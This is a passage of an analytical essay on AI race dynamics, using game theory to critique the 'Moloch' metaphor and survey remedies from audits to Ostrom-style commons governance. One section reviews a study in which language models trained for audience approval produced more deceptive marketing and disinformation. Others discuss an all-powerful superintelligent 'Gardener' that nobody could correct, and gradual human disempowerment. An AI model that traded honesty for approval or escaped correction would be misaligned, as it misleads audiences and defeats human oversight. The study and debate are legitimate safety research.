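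In the race that harms its winner, if one company goes fast alone, both companies get a payoff of 1, perhaps because its product causes a disaster that hits everyone. Being careful is better by 3 units if the rival is careful and by 1 unit if the rival is fast, so a company that understands these payoffs will not race, even against a rival that does. If both race anyway, either they have misjudged the danger or the people in charge have different payoffs from their company, as when a chief executive gains fame from a launch that later ruins the business. The companies don't need an agreement to stop racing, because each has enough reason to stop alone.

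Companies can also disagree about which game they are in. Suppose A thinks the danger is small and sees a prisoner's dilemma, while B takes the danger more seriously and sees a stag hunt. A goes fast whatever B does, and B expects this and goes fast too. B would slow down if A did, so a change in A's estimate of the danger could end the race, even though both companies look equally trapped.

Writers can conflate different games without mentioning a demon. *The Tragedy of Productivity* sets out five conditions for a "structural tragedy", one of which is that defecting pays better than cooperating. It counts bank runs among its examples, but a bank run is a stag hunt. Suppose a depositor can withdraw $100 today or wait and receive $105. Waiting is better unless enough other depositors withdraw to empty the bank, which is why a credible deposit guarantee can stop a run. The paper then ranks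 AI as far harder to coordinate than bank runs or nuclear weapons, on an index that treats them all as the same kind of problem.

### Grace's doubts about the arms race

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She had noticed that people who feared AI might kill everyone rarely considered trying to slow it down, partly because they thought AI was an arms race. She therefore spelled out what an arms race is. Each of two players can spend one unit to build weapons, and a player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes all ten units of the other's property.

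She then changed the rules so that building destroys everything both players own. In a milder version, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and if the players survive, the arms race rules apply. Her rules give these payoffs:

| | Arms race | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Holds back while the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
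| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by building, whatever the other does. If building is certain to cause destruction, it is always the worse choice, so a rival's project is no reason to start one. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt.

Under the same rules, the kind of game depends on the chance of destruction, *d*. A player who builds alone expects 9 − 20*d*, which is negative once *d* passes 45%. Below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 90%, a player should hold back even if the other builds. Grace stresses that she made these numbers up, and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of some research. The example still supports her main point, that a person has to estimate the danger before deciding whether AI is an arms race.

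They also show that a stag hunt can require a lot of trust. Suppose the chance of destruction is 50%, and let *p* now be the chance that the other player holds back. A player who holds back expects −10(1 − *p*), and one who builds expects −*p* − 6(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above 80%. A player who is 70% sure that the other will hold back should still build, although both would prefer that nobody did.

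Grace also made a spreadsheet in which two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, one developer does best to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, even though the conditions seem to favour racing. An AI without proper safeguards has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into some mediocre state. The opponent puts everything into speed and has somewhat worse judgement about what to do after winning. Safety is still the better choice because half the benefit of the developer's safety work reaches the opponent, who is going to win. This result depends on the opponent using the research, which Grace's imagined critic in the same essay doubts.

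Grace thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a heroic treaty that keeps everyone from doing what they want. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, and no treaty is needed because almost nobody wants to. If building a dangerous AI is bad for the builder, accurate information might do much to prevent it.

She suspects that the idea of a race persists because it is easier to imagine "us" and "them" in a fight than to keep track of billions of people with mixed interests, but she did not test this. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she tried to separate what people are doing from what would benefit them. Chess champions might play chess very hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Companies might likewise race hard even though nothing in their situation rewards it.

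She suggests replacing the arms race metaphor with one in which several cities each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. This metaphor has agents too, but they are inside the prize, so it leads readers to consider whether the prize is worth having. Its weakness is that the Trojans could not change what was in the horse by pulling more slowly, whereas an AI company can use extra time to make its system safer.

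### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Other writers think the incentive to race is real. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind in AI could be left behind permanently, so any treaty would be unstable because each side would fear the other was about to break out of it. In 2026, Hunter Ash contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its ability to retaliate deters others. He wrote that people worried about superintelligence see building one and using it as the same act. The loser cannot retaliate, so each side has to build unless it thinks the chance of doom is well above 50%.

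Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, worked out when such an argument holds. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, they imagine two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c* because of the added danger.

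Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*, the harm from the danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c* and a stag hunt if it is less. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1. If *c* is 3, it is a stag hunt in which each country needs to be more than 60% sure that the other will hold back (1.8 divided by 3). The title therefore names only one of the model's two results.

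The model leaves out the kind of race that harms its winner. It assumes that someone is certain to build AGI and that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, a country adds no danger by following, so it always follows, however large *c* is. The assumption about danger is wrong if a second reckless project would make things worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a plain prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which both sides sabotage each other although cooperation would bring more growth.

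*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, responds to Ash and Aschenbrenner. In its model, nothing changes if nobody builds, and if one side builds, it either wins or causes doom. When the other side pauses, building is worth the risk only if the chance of doom is below a threshold. That threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure, if doom is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, each side does better to pause when the other pauses, so the game is a stag hunt.

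How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold, and the essay treats that as an answer to Ash's fear of losing. But the worse losing would be, the more each side needs to trust the other to pause. Suppose winning is worth 10 and doom −90, with a 20% chance of doom. If losing is worth −10, a side should pause when it is more than 44% sure that the other will. If losing is worth −30, it needs to be more than 62% sure. Ash is right that a fear of losing makes a pause harder to reach, but wrong that it makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

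The payoffs also depend on who is deciding. One reader of the essay pointed out that for someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing, building it soon could decide whether they die or live more or less forever. The author doubted that government officials think this way but thought the heads of AI companies might well. A country and a chief executive who face the same rival may therefore be in different games.

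All these models treat the players as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, let one country be ahead and assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Depending on the size of the lead and how bad a catastrophe would be, both countries may race, both may pause, or each may do whatever the other does. In a fourth case, which they call "Subversion", the leader prefers to pause but the country behind races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up. Here only the country behind needs a different incentive. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the assumed numbers deserve scrutiny, though the fourth case does not depend on the figure being exactly 15%.

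The models are more alike than their titles suggest. When the players see little danger compared with the prize, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and when they see more, they are usually in a stag hunt. The size of the danger and how much the people in charge care about it remain in dispute. The companies' behaviour is only weak evidence of which game they are in. Anthropic promised to delay if its close competitors could show they had contained catastrophic risk. A company in a stag hunt would make that promise, but so might a company in a prisoner's dilemma if it expected never to have to keep it.

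### When rivals know each other's strength

A race can also become more dangerous because of what the rivals know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

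A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
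| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and neither knows how skilled anyone is, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

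A team that knows its own skill is low takes more risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. In equilibrium, it sets its safety at half its skill. When both teams know everything, the stronger one sets its safety at a level where catching up is not worth the danger for the other. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, though neither team has made a mistake. An agreement on full safety would no longer help the weaker team, because with an enmity of 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The race is a coordination failure when judged from before the teams learned their skills, because agreeing on full safety then would have given each a 50% chance of success instead of about 29%.

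Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are always safest knowing nothing, but that knowing everyone's skill can be safer than knowing only their own if skill matters little and the teams are not very hostile. Their summary, that more information means more danger, omits this exception. With two teams, µ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 50% if nobody knows anything, 78% if teams know only their own skill and 67% if they know everyone's.

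AI companies constantly compare their models on public benchmarks. This model of the race gives a reason to worry about those comparisons, a worry that probably would not occur to people who picture a demon. This does not mean secrecy is good in general, because the model concerns information about rivals' capabilities, while a company in a stag hunt needs to know what its rival will do. Evidence that a rival is testing its models carefully could slow a race even if news of its benchmark scores speeds it up.

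### Risks with no single culprit

The Moloch metaphor is most useful to researchers as a reminder that a disaster can happen without a villain. Several lines of AI research now start from this idea, and most do not personify anything.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that analysts had mostly sorted the dangers of AI into deliberate misuse and accidental failure. Some dangers fit neither category, and one of their examples is AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. If AI makes hidden missiles easier to find, each country may fear that an enemy could destroy its weapons before it can retaliate, and may be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The software works as intended and nobody has misused it, but war has become more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this perspective structural because it looks at the incentives around a technology as well as the people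 who use it. A structural explanation of the missile case can name the countries, the weapons and the reason each side is afraid, so personifying the problem as a demon adds nothing to the explanation.

The word "structural" can be vague too. As *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out, there is no clear boundary around the risks in which structural causes are especially important. If a company cuts its testing to keep up with a rival, and a criminal then uses the flawed model, the harm involves misuse, technical failure and competition. To the AI researcher Rohin Shah, the word also suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he contrasted it with "accident", since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

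*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories of human extinction in which no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies supply each other with materials, tools and electricity until they no longer need anyone outside their network. Pressure to produce keeps the companies doing this. A critic asked when a company that was really serving its shareholders would start using its resources against them. Neither "competitive pressure" nor "Moloch" is a full answer, which has to identify a decision that each company would make and explain why its owners could not or would not reverse it. Another reader asked for a study of just one robust agent-agnostic process, with evidence that it exists.

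*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides failures in systems of many interacting AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two self-driving cars miscoordinate if both want to avoid a crash but one swerves left and the other right, into its path. Their interests don't conflict and they have nothing to sacrifice, so this is not a multipolar trap.

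Collusion fits the name "Moloch" even less well. Language Log links to economists' work on AI agents that fix prices and divide up markets. These agents cooperate successfully at their customers' expense, and more competition would help. Someone who blames Moloch for whatever goes wrong among many agents may assume that the agents need to cooperate more, which would make collusion worse.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover by machines. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them. Competition can speed this up, since a company that keeps expensive human staff may lose to one that does not. But a monopoly could also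 replace its workers to save money, and a government with no foreign rivals could come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of citizens. "Moloch" therefore describes only part of this danger, and a reader who takes it for the whole might think that ending the competition would solve the problem.

So none of these accounts needs a personified cause. The name may still have helped some researchers notice such risks, as it did for the researcher in Oxford who proposed studying Alexander's idea, but it does little to help researchers distinguish one risk from another once they have noticed them.

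### What "Moloch's Bargain" tested

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University reported that language models trained to win over an audience became less honest, a result they called "Moloch's Bargain". According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

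El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts based on news articles. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters with different biographies. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down some thoughts, and chose one message.

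The researchers trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model wrote two messages, and the researchers trained it to imitate the one most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. They discarded the other message. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the 20 characters had thought of both messages. One model trained with text feedback described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the number of people killed in a bombing from 78 to 80.

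To measure success, the researchers compared messages from each trained model with messages from the same model before training. "6.3% more sales" means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of these comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. They asked a stronger model, GPT-4o, to look for dishonest or harmful content in each message. The table gives some of the results. Misleading messages are those containing misrepresentation in sales and disinformation elsewhere.

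| Task and model | Training | Wins above 50%, in points | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
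| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of the headline results pair figures from different runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deception comes from Llama with text feedback. In the elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from one run.

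The 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, its results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the increase is smaller than the variation between checks of the same messages. The rise in disinformation on social media for Qwen is much more convincing, since the rate nearly tripled and hardly varied between checks.

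El and Zou tested whether the gain in sales would carry over to real people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 520 times (56.2%), which closely matches the simulation. This confirms that training made the pitches more appealing, but it does not show that dishonesty was the reason.

The results were less clear when the researchers described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of with biographies. The models still became more persuasive. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but disinformation in the elections did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. El and Zou acknowledge that the effect depends on the audience and the type of harm.

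In a bargain with Moloch, a model should gain an advantage by giving up honesty, but some of the results do not fit this. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half under rejection fine-tuning, but it won almost no additional customers. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. In most other cases, success and harm rose together, which justifies further investigation. The researchers could test whether one caused the other by checking whether misleading messages beat honest ones about the same product.

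The study mainly tested training on audience approval rather than competition. During training, both messages came from the same model. No rival learned from its defeats, and no model risked losing its place in the market if its messages stayed honest. A company with no competitors could train its advertising model the same way, by showing customers two drafts and keeping the more popular one. When the researchers tested the trained model, it did face an opponent, but this was its own earlier version, which did not change.

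The study is still relevant to competition because, as El and Zou argue, companies that compete for customers have a strong reason to train models on approval. The experiment links that training to dishonesty in some cases, but it did not test whether competition leads companies to train models this way. The title, with its subtitle about models that "compete for audiences", makes it easy to think that the experiment covered both steps. Language Log described Alexander's traps as a race to the bottom among many agents and wrote that the same evolutionary forces apply to AI agents "in exactly the same way". That may be true, but the experiment had no population of competing agents in which to observe it.

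Testing whether competition makes models dishonest would require at least two conditions. In one, a model would learn from an audience that rates its messages one at a time, with no rival. In the other, it would learn against rivals that are also learning. If dishonesty rose equally in both, the cause would be the pursuit of approval. If it rose more in the condition with rivals, and a model that stayed honest kept losing to them, the researchers would have found a multipolar trap.

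## Which remedies come to mind

Personifying coordination failure as a god makes a better god the obvious remedy. Alexander proposes the Gardener, a superintelligence with human values, named for his idea that the opposite of a trap is a garden. He considers a Gardener over the entire universe the only way to stop competition from eroding everything people care about.

### From a god to a Gardener

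His argument has seven steps, which do not all rest on the same kind of support.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Whoever sacrifices a shared value gains an edge, so the others have to follow. | Incentives |
| 2. An agreement stops this if something enforces it. | Incentives |
| 3. A well-governed community with ruthless rivals outside will lose to them, copy them or spend ever more on defence. | Incentives, if the outside competition is harsh enough |
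| 4. Technology will remove the other restraints on competition. | A forecast |
| 5. One ruler must therefore govern everyone. | Mostly imagery |
| 6. The first superintelligence will be far enough ahead to suppress its rivals permanently. | A forecast |
| 7. People can give it human values, and it will keep them. | An assumption |

The fish farms show the weakness of the fifth step. A fine of more than $299 a month on all thousand farms would keep every filter on. Any farm that escaped the fine would go back to polluting, but whoever collects it doesn't need to rule anything beyond the lake or share the farmers' deepest values. The rule only has to cover everyone who competes, and two countries can keep such a rule with nobody above them by inspecting each other's missile bases. The idea that a single ruler is needed comes from the story of Moloch. Alexander writes that "Only another god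 can kill Moloch", and a fine doesn't seem like a remedy when the problem is pictured as a god.

The word "kill" also makes the job sound as if it has an end, whereas the lake would need its inspectors for good.

Alexander's better reason for wanting a ruler is that enforcers have incentives too. A government that could stop companies from polluting also competes for votes and donations. He considers monarchy as a way out, since a king who has already won every contest doesn't have to sacrifice anything to win. Real kings are never this secure, because they depend on generals and officials who can replace them. A superintelligence that needed no supporters would avoid the problem, so "god" here describes an enforcer that nobody can pressure. For the same reason, nobody could correct it if its values turned out to be wrong.

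Readers in the crime experiments leaned towards enforcement when the text called crime a beast. Describing coordination failure as a demon might have a similar effect, but nobody has tested this with Moloch. Alexander might have reached the same conclusion without the demon. He was reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at the time, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that Bostrom had argued in very similar terms in 2004, ten years before Alexander's essay.

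### The price of a Gardener

Carlsmith objects that following the argument means risking tyranny to escape anarchy. Alexander sets out this choice fairly in the middle of his essay. Perfect coordination under one authority could produce a Stalin, while complete freedom from authority leaves people in every trap that competition can create. He calls this a really hard problem but has made his choice by the end, and Carlsmith concludes that Alexander "will risk Stalin, at least substantially."

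The Gardener also resembles the danger it is meant to prevent. People fear an AI that wants to rule the universe and use everything in it for its own purposes. The Gardener would do the same for better purposes. Someone who trusts those purposes may not mind, but would-be dictators usually trust their own purposes too. This is one reason many societies divide power instead of looking for the right person to hold all of it.

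Carlsmith also objects that the case for a Gardener depends on unsettled questions, such as how well superhuman minds would coordinate without a ruler. Yudkowsky, though pessimistic about AI, generally expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps. If he is right, the rivals that Alexander fears might reach an agreement on their own, although it might not include humans.

Another open question is how much of a disadvantage it is to be good. Suppose two groups start out equally rich. One cares only about growth and grows by 3% a year. The other also spends money on art, leisure and looking after the weak, and grows by 2%. After a century, the second group has 27% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries it has less than 1%. If its decency instead costs it 10% of its wealth once, and both groups then grow at the same rate, its share stays at 47%. Alexander's forecast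 assumes a disadvantage that compounds, as in the first case.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, adds that Alexander's essay doesn't adequately distinguish two problems. The first is the kind found in an arms race, where all sides would rather spend less on weapons, so an agreement would help them all. The second is competition with beings whose values give them a built-in advantage. His example is "locusts", which want only to grow and consume, and might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A machine that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would accept a truce, since the waste would leave it with fewer paperclips, but locusts would refuse because they like burning galaxies.

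A conflict with locusts is not a coordination failure, because the locusts do not regret the result. The only remedies are to keep such beings from arising or from growing powerful, and that would take something like a Gardener. A Gardener would have far more power than is needed to settle an ordinary arms race. Alexander uses the name Moloch for both problems, so a reader can easily mistake an argument about locusts for one about companies.

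During the talk, Carlsmith called his own term "locusts" a biasing label, and when answering questions he said he felt bad about using it so much because it implied that these beings were pests. He suggested "power maximizer" instead, then slipped back into saying "locusts" and apologised. His worry makes sense, since people usually exterminate pests without considering what they want.

He still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on this kind of competition, but he wants people to face how frightening that restraint is. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him.

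### When a strong authority might be worth the risk

The best reply to Carlsmith draws on Bostrom's term "singleton", which means a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, able to prevent destructive competition. A singleton could be a superintelligence, a dictator, a democratic world government, or even a set of shared norms strong enough to enforce themselves. Alexander's Gardener is only one kind of singleton, so an objection to tyranny does not rule out the others. The objection still applies to the methods people might use to create a singleton, because a plan for a democratic world government could end in a dictatorship.

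In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why people might need a singleton anyway. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Carlsmith summarises this condition as limited policing, limited ability to solve problems between countries, and people with a wide range of motives, including a few who would kill everyone.

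One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Suppose a million people have the means and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 63% a year. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the risk drops to about 1% a year, but over a century this adds up to 63% again. They would have to stop 99.99% to bring the century's risk down to 1%. Bostrom therefore considers extreme measures, including a device that everyone would have to wear so that the authorities could watch them constantly.

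Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Carlsmith calls the hypothesis a special case, because disaster follows by definition unless the world changes. He accepts bans on making biological weapons at home and regulation of nuclear weapons, and says that if the same reasoning applies to AI, people should follow it.

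Bostrom's reply is strongest for individuals who want destruction, since fines and treaties do not deter them. But these individuals are not caught in a multipolar trap. AI companies are few, their names are public, and they do not want a disaster. To restrain them, governments would need to inspect some companies and data centres, which is a much smaller task than watching everyone. The case for watching everyone becomes stronger if the companies release systems that let any angry person cause a catastrophe.

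OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* addresses both dangers. It favors a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, but it also rejects a world in which any individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people. It opposes letting one company or a small group of them determine the basic structure of society, a position that presumably counts against a Gardener too.

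### A remedy for each game

Someone who starts from the payoffs will ask why each company races, and the answer is different in each of the three games.

| Game | Why a company races | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | It gains by going fast whatever its rival does | A penalty larger than the gain |
| Stag hunt | It does not trust its rival to be careful | Evidence that the rival is being careful |
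| Race that harms its winner | It has misjudged the danger, or its managers gain from something that hurts the company | Better evidence of the danger, and managers who share the losses |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of just over one unit is enough only if a fast company always gets caught. If inspectors catch it half the time, the fine has to be more than two units. On the lake, if inspectors find a disconnected filter only one month in ten, the fine has to be more than $2,990. Poor inspections therefore require very large fines, which a company about to go bankrupt may ignore because it cannot pay them.

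In the stag hunt, a company is better off being careful if it is more than 50% sure that its rival is careful too. Suppose it starts out 40% sure. An auditor then examines the rival, using a test that passes every careful company and a quarter of fast ones. If the rival passes, the chance that it is careful rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 73%, and the company should slow down even without a threat. But if the test passes 80% of fast companies, a pass raises the chance to only about 45%, and the company should keep racing. The audit can change the company's best choice only if it fails more than a third of fast companies. In a prisoner's dilemma without a penalty, even a strict audit would not change that choice.

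In a race that harms its winner, evidence of the danger helps, such as a convincing test that shows a model escaping its safeguards. Fines and audits of rivals are unnecessary. If the managers understand the danger but expect to profit anyway, the law could make them personally liable for part of the damage. Evidence of greater danger can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as in Grace's example, and evidence of less danger can turn it back.

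A reliable fine of more than one unit works in all three games. It makes care the better choice in the stag hunt as well, and in the race that harms its winner, no well-informed company would race and have to pay it. People who don't know which game they are in therefore have a good reason to prefer penalties. Penalties require an authority that can impose them, so Alexander is right to look for an enforcer, but the enforcer only has to be strong enough to take away more than a racer gains.

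### Fisheries and wells without a ruler

Competitors can also enforce the rules themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed a shared resource for decades or centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she criticised writers who started from the prisoner's dilemma or the tragedy of the commons and concluded that a strong state, or private ownership, was the "only" way. She pointed out that fishers and farmers, unlike the prisoners in the story, can often change the rules.

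Ostrom also warned that policies based on metaphors can have very different results from those people expect. Several poor countries nationalised forests that villages had looked after. The governments could not pay for enough guards, so the forests became open to anyone. Nationalisation resembles Alexander's fifth step, since officials assumed that only a central ruler could protect a shared resource. But governments had other reasons to want the forests, such as timber revenue, so the example does not show that a metaphor caused the damage.

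Her best-known example of success is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers were fighting over the best places to fish. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a list of named places, far enough apart that their nets did not interfere. Each September they drew lots for starting places. Each boat moved one place east every day until January, then one place west each day after that, so everybody got a turn at the good spots. The rules were easy to enforce because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there to notice an intruder.

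Companies and cities that pumped groundwater near Los Angeles faced a harder problem, because they could not see how much the others were taking. In one basin, where overpumping was letting seawater into the wells, they drew up an agreement to pump less. It took effect only once users with at least 80% of the water rights had signed it, which solved the stag hunt part of the problem because nobody had to cut back alone. The users wrote their own rules but relied on a court to make them binding and have them enforced. An official measured and published what each user pumped.

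Laboratory games give a cleaner comparison. In experiments that Ostrom published with James Walker and Roy Gardner in 1992, groups of eight people shared a resource that paid less the more they used it. Groups that couldn't talk earned about a fifth of the possible gains. Groups that could talk between rounds earned about three quarters, although nobody enforced their promises. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned about nine tenths, after subtracting the cost of the fines. The games lasted many rounds, so players could respond when someone broke a promise.

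Other communities failed. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, trawlers, small boats and tourist charter boats competed for the same fish and never agreed on rules. In the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, fishers took turns fairly but could not limit the number of nets, partly because politicians blocked enforcement. From cases like these, Ostrom identified conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. The boundaries of the resource and the group of users were clear. The rules suited local conditions, and users could help change them. Monitors were accountable to the users, penalties started small and rose with repeat offences, and disputes could be settled cheaply. Governments let the users organise, and large systems did so in several layers.

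AI companies meet some of these conditions, since the few at the frontier know each other and interact repeatedly. But new companies can enter from countries outside any agreement, and one company cannot see another's training runs the way a fisher can see another's boat. Rising penalties also work only if everyone can survive a first offence. A fishing village can recover from a bad season and try a new rule, as Alanya did for ten years, but if one reckless AI system could cause a catastrophe, there may be no second attempt. Ostrom's evidence shows that a coordination failure can end without a ruler, but it gives much less reason to expect that AI companies will manage without one.

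### An accord with deadlines and no penalties

In autumn 2026, American officials and AI companies proposed several remedies. Each depends on an assumption about the payoffs, though no evidence connects these remedies to the Moloch metaphor.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

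The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December. The White House then published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies that miss their deadlines face no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

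Without penalties, the accord suits a stag hunt, in which each company would be careful if it could trust the others to be careful too. It could also help in a race that harms even its winner, if an auditor finds a danger that a company's managers missed. It changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, although a company caught breaking a public promise may lose customers or prompt Congress to pass a law.

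Even in a stag hunt, the first deadline will give rivals very little reassurance, because a careful company and a fast one can both hire an auditor. A company's trust in its rival stays at 40%, as it does in the audit example when the auditor passes everyone. Trust could rise later if the auditors publish results and fail companies that cut corners. The auditors need a common standard to do this, but the published commitments ask for "minimum internal standards", which could differ from company to company.

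The accord also has the boundary problem that Ostrom found at Bodrum. No Chinese developer has signed it, and neither have Microsoft or Amazon. This may not matter much if the six companies are mainly worried about each other. But if they race because of a company outside the accord, even good audits of the six will not slow them down.

### Limits on what AI can do

OpenAI went further in November by proposing limits on the systems themselves. Jakub Pachocki put forward a first version, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Downes (2026) quotes in a piece of the same title. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should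 have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold.

Altman and Brockman want to limit the race without ending it, because they do not treat competition as an enemy. They write that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Their remedy is nearly the opposite of Alexander's, in which one power wins and the competition stops.

Pachocki suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Companies could all adopt the same limits, with each promising not to go below a certain perplexity until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI.

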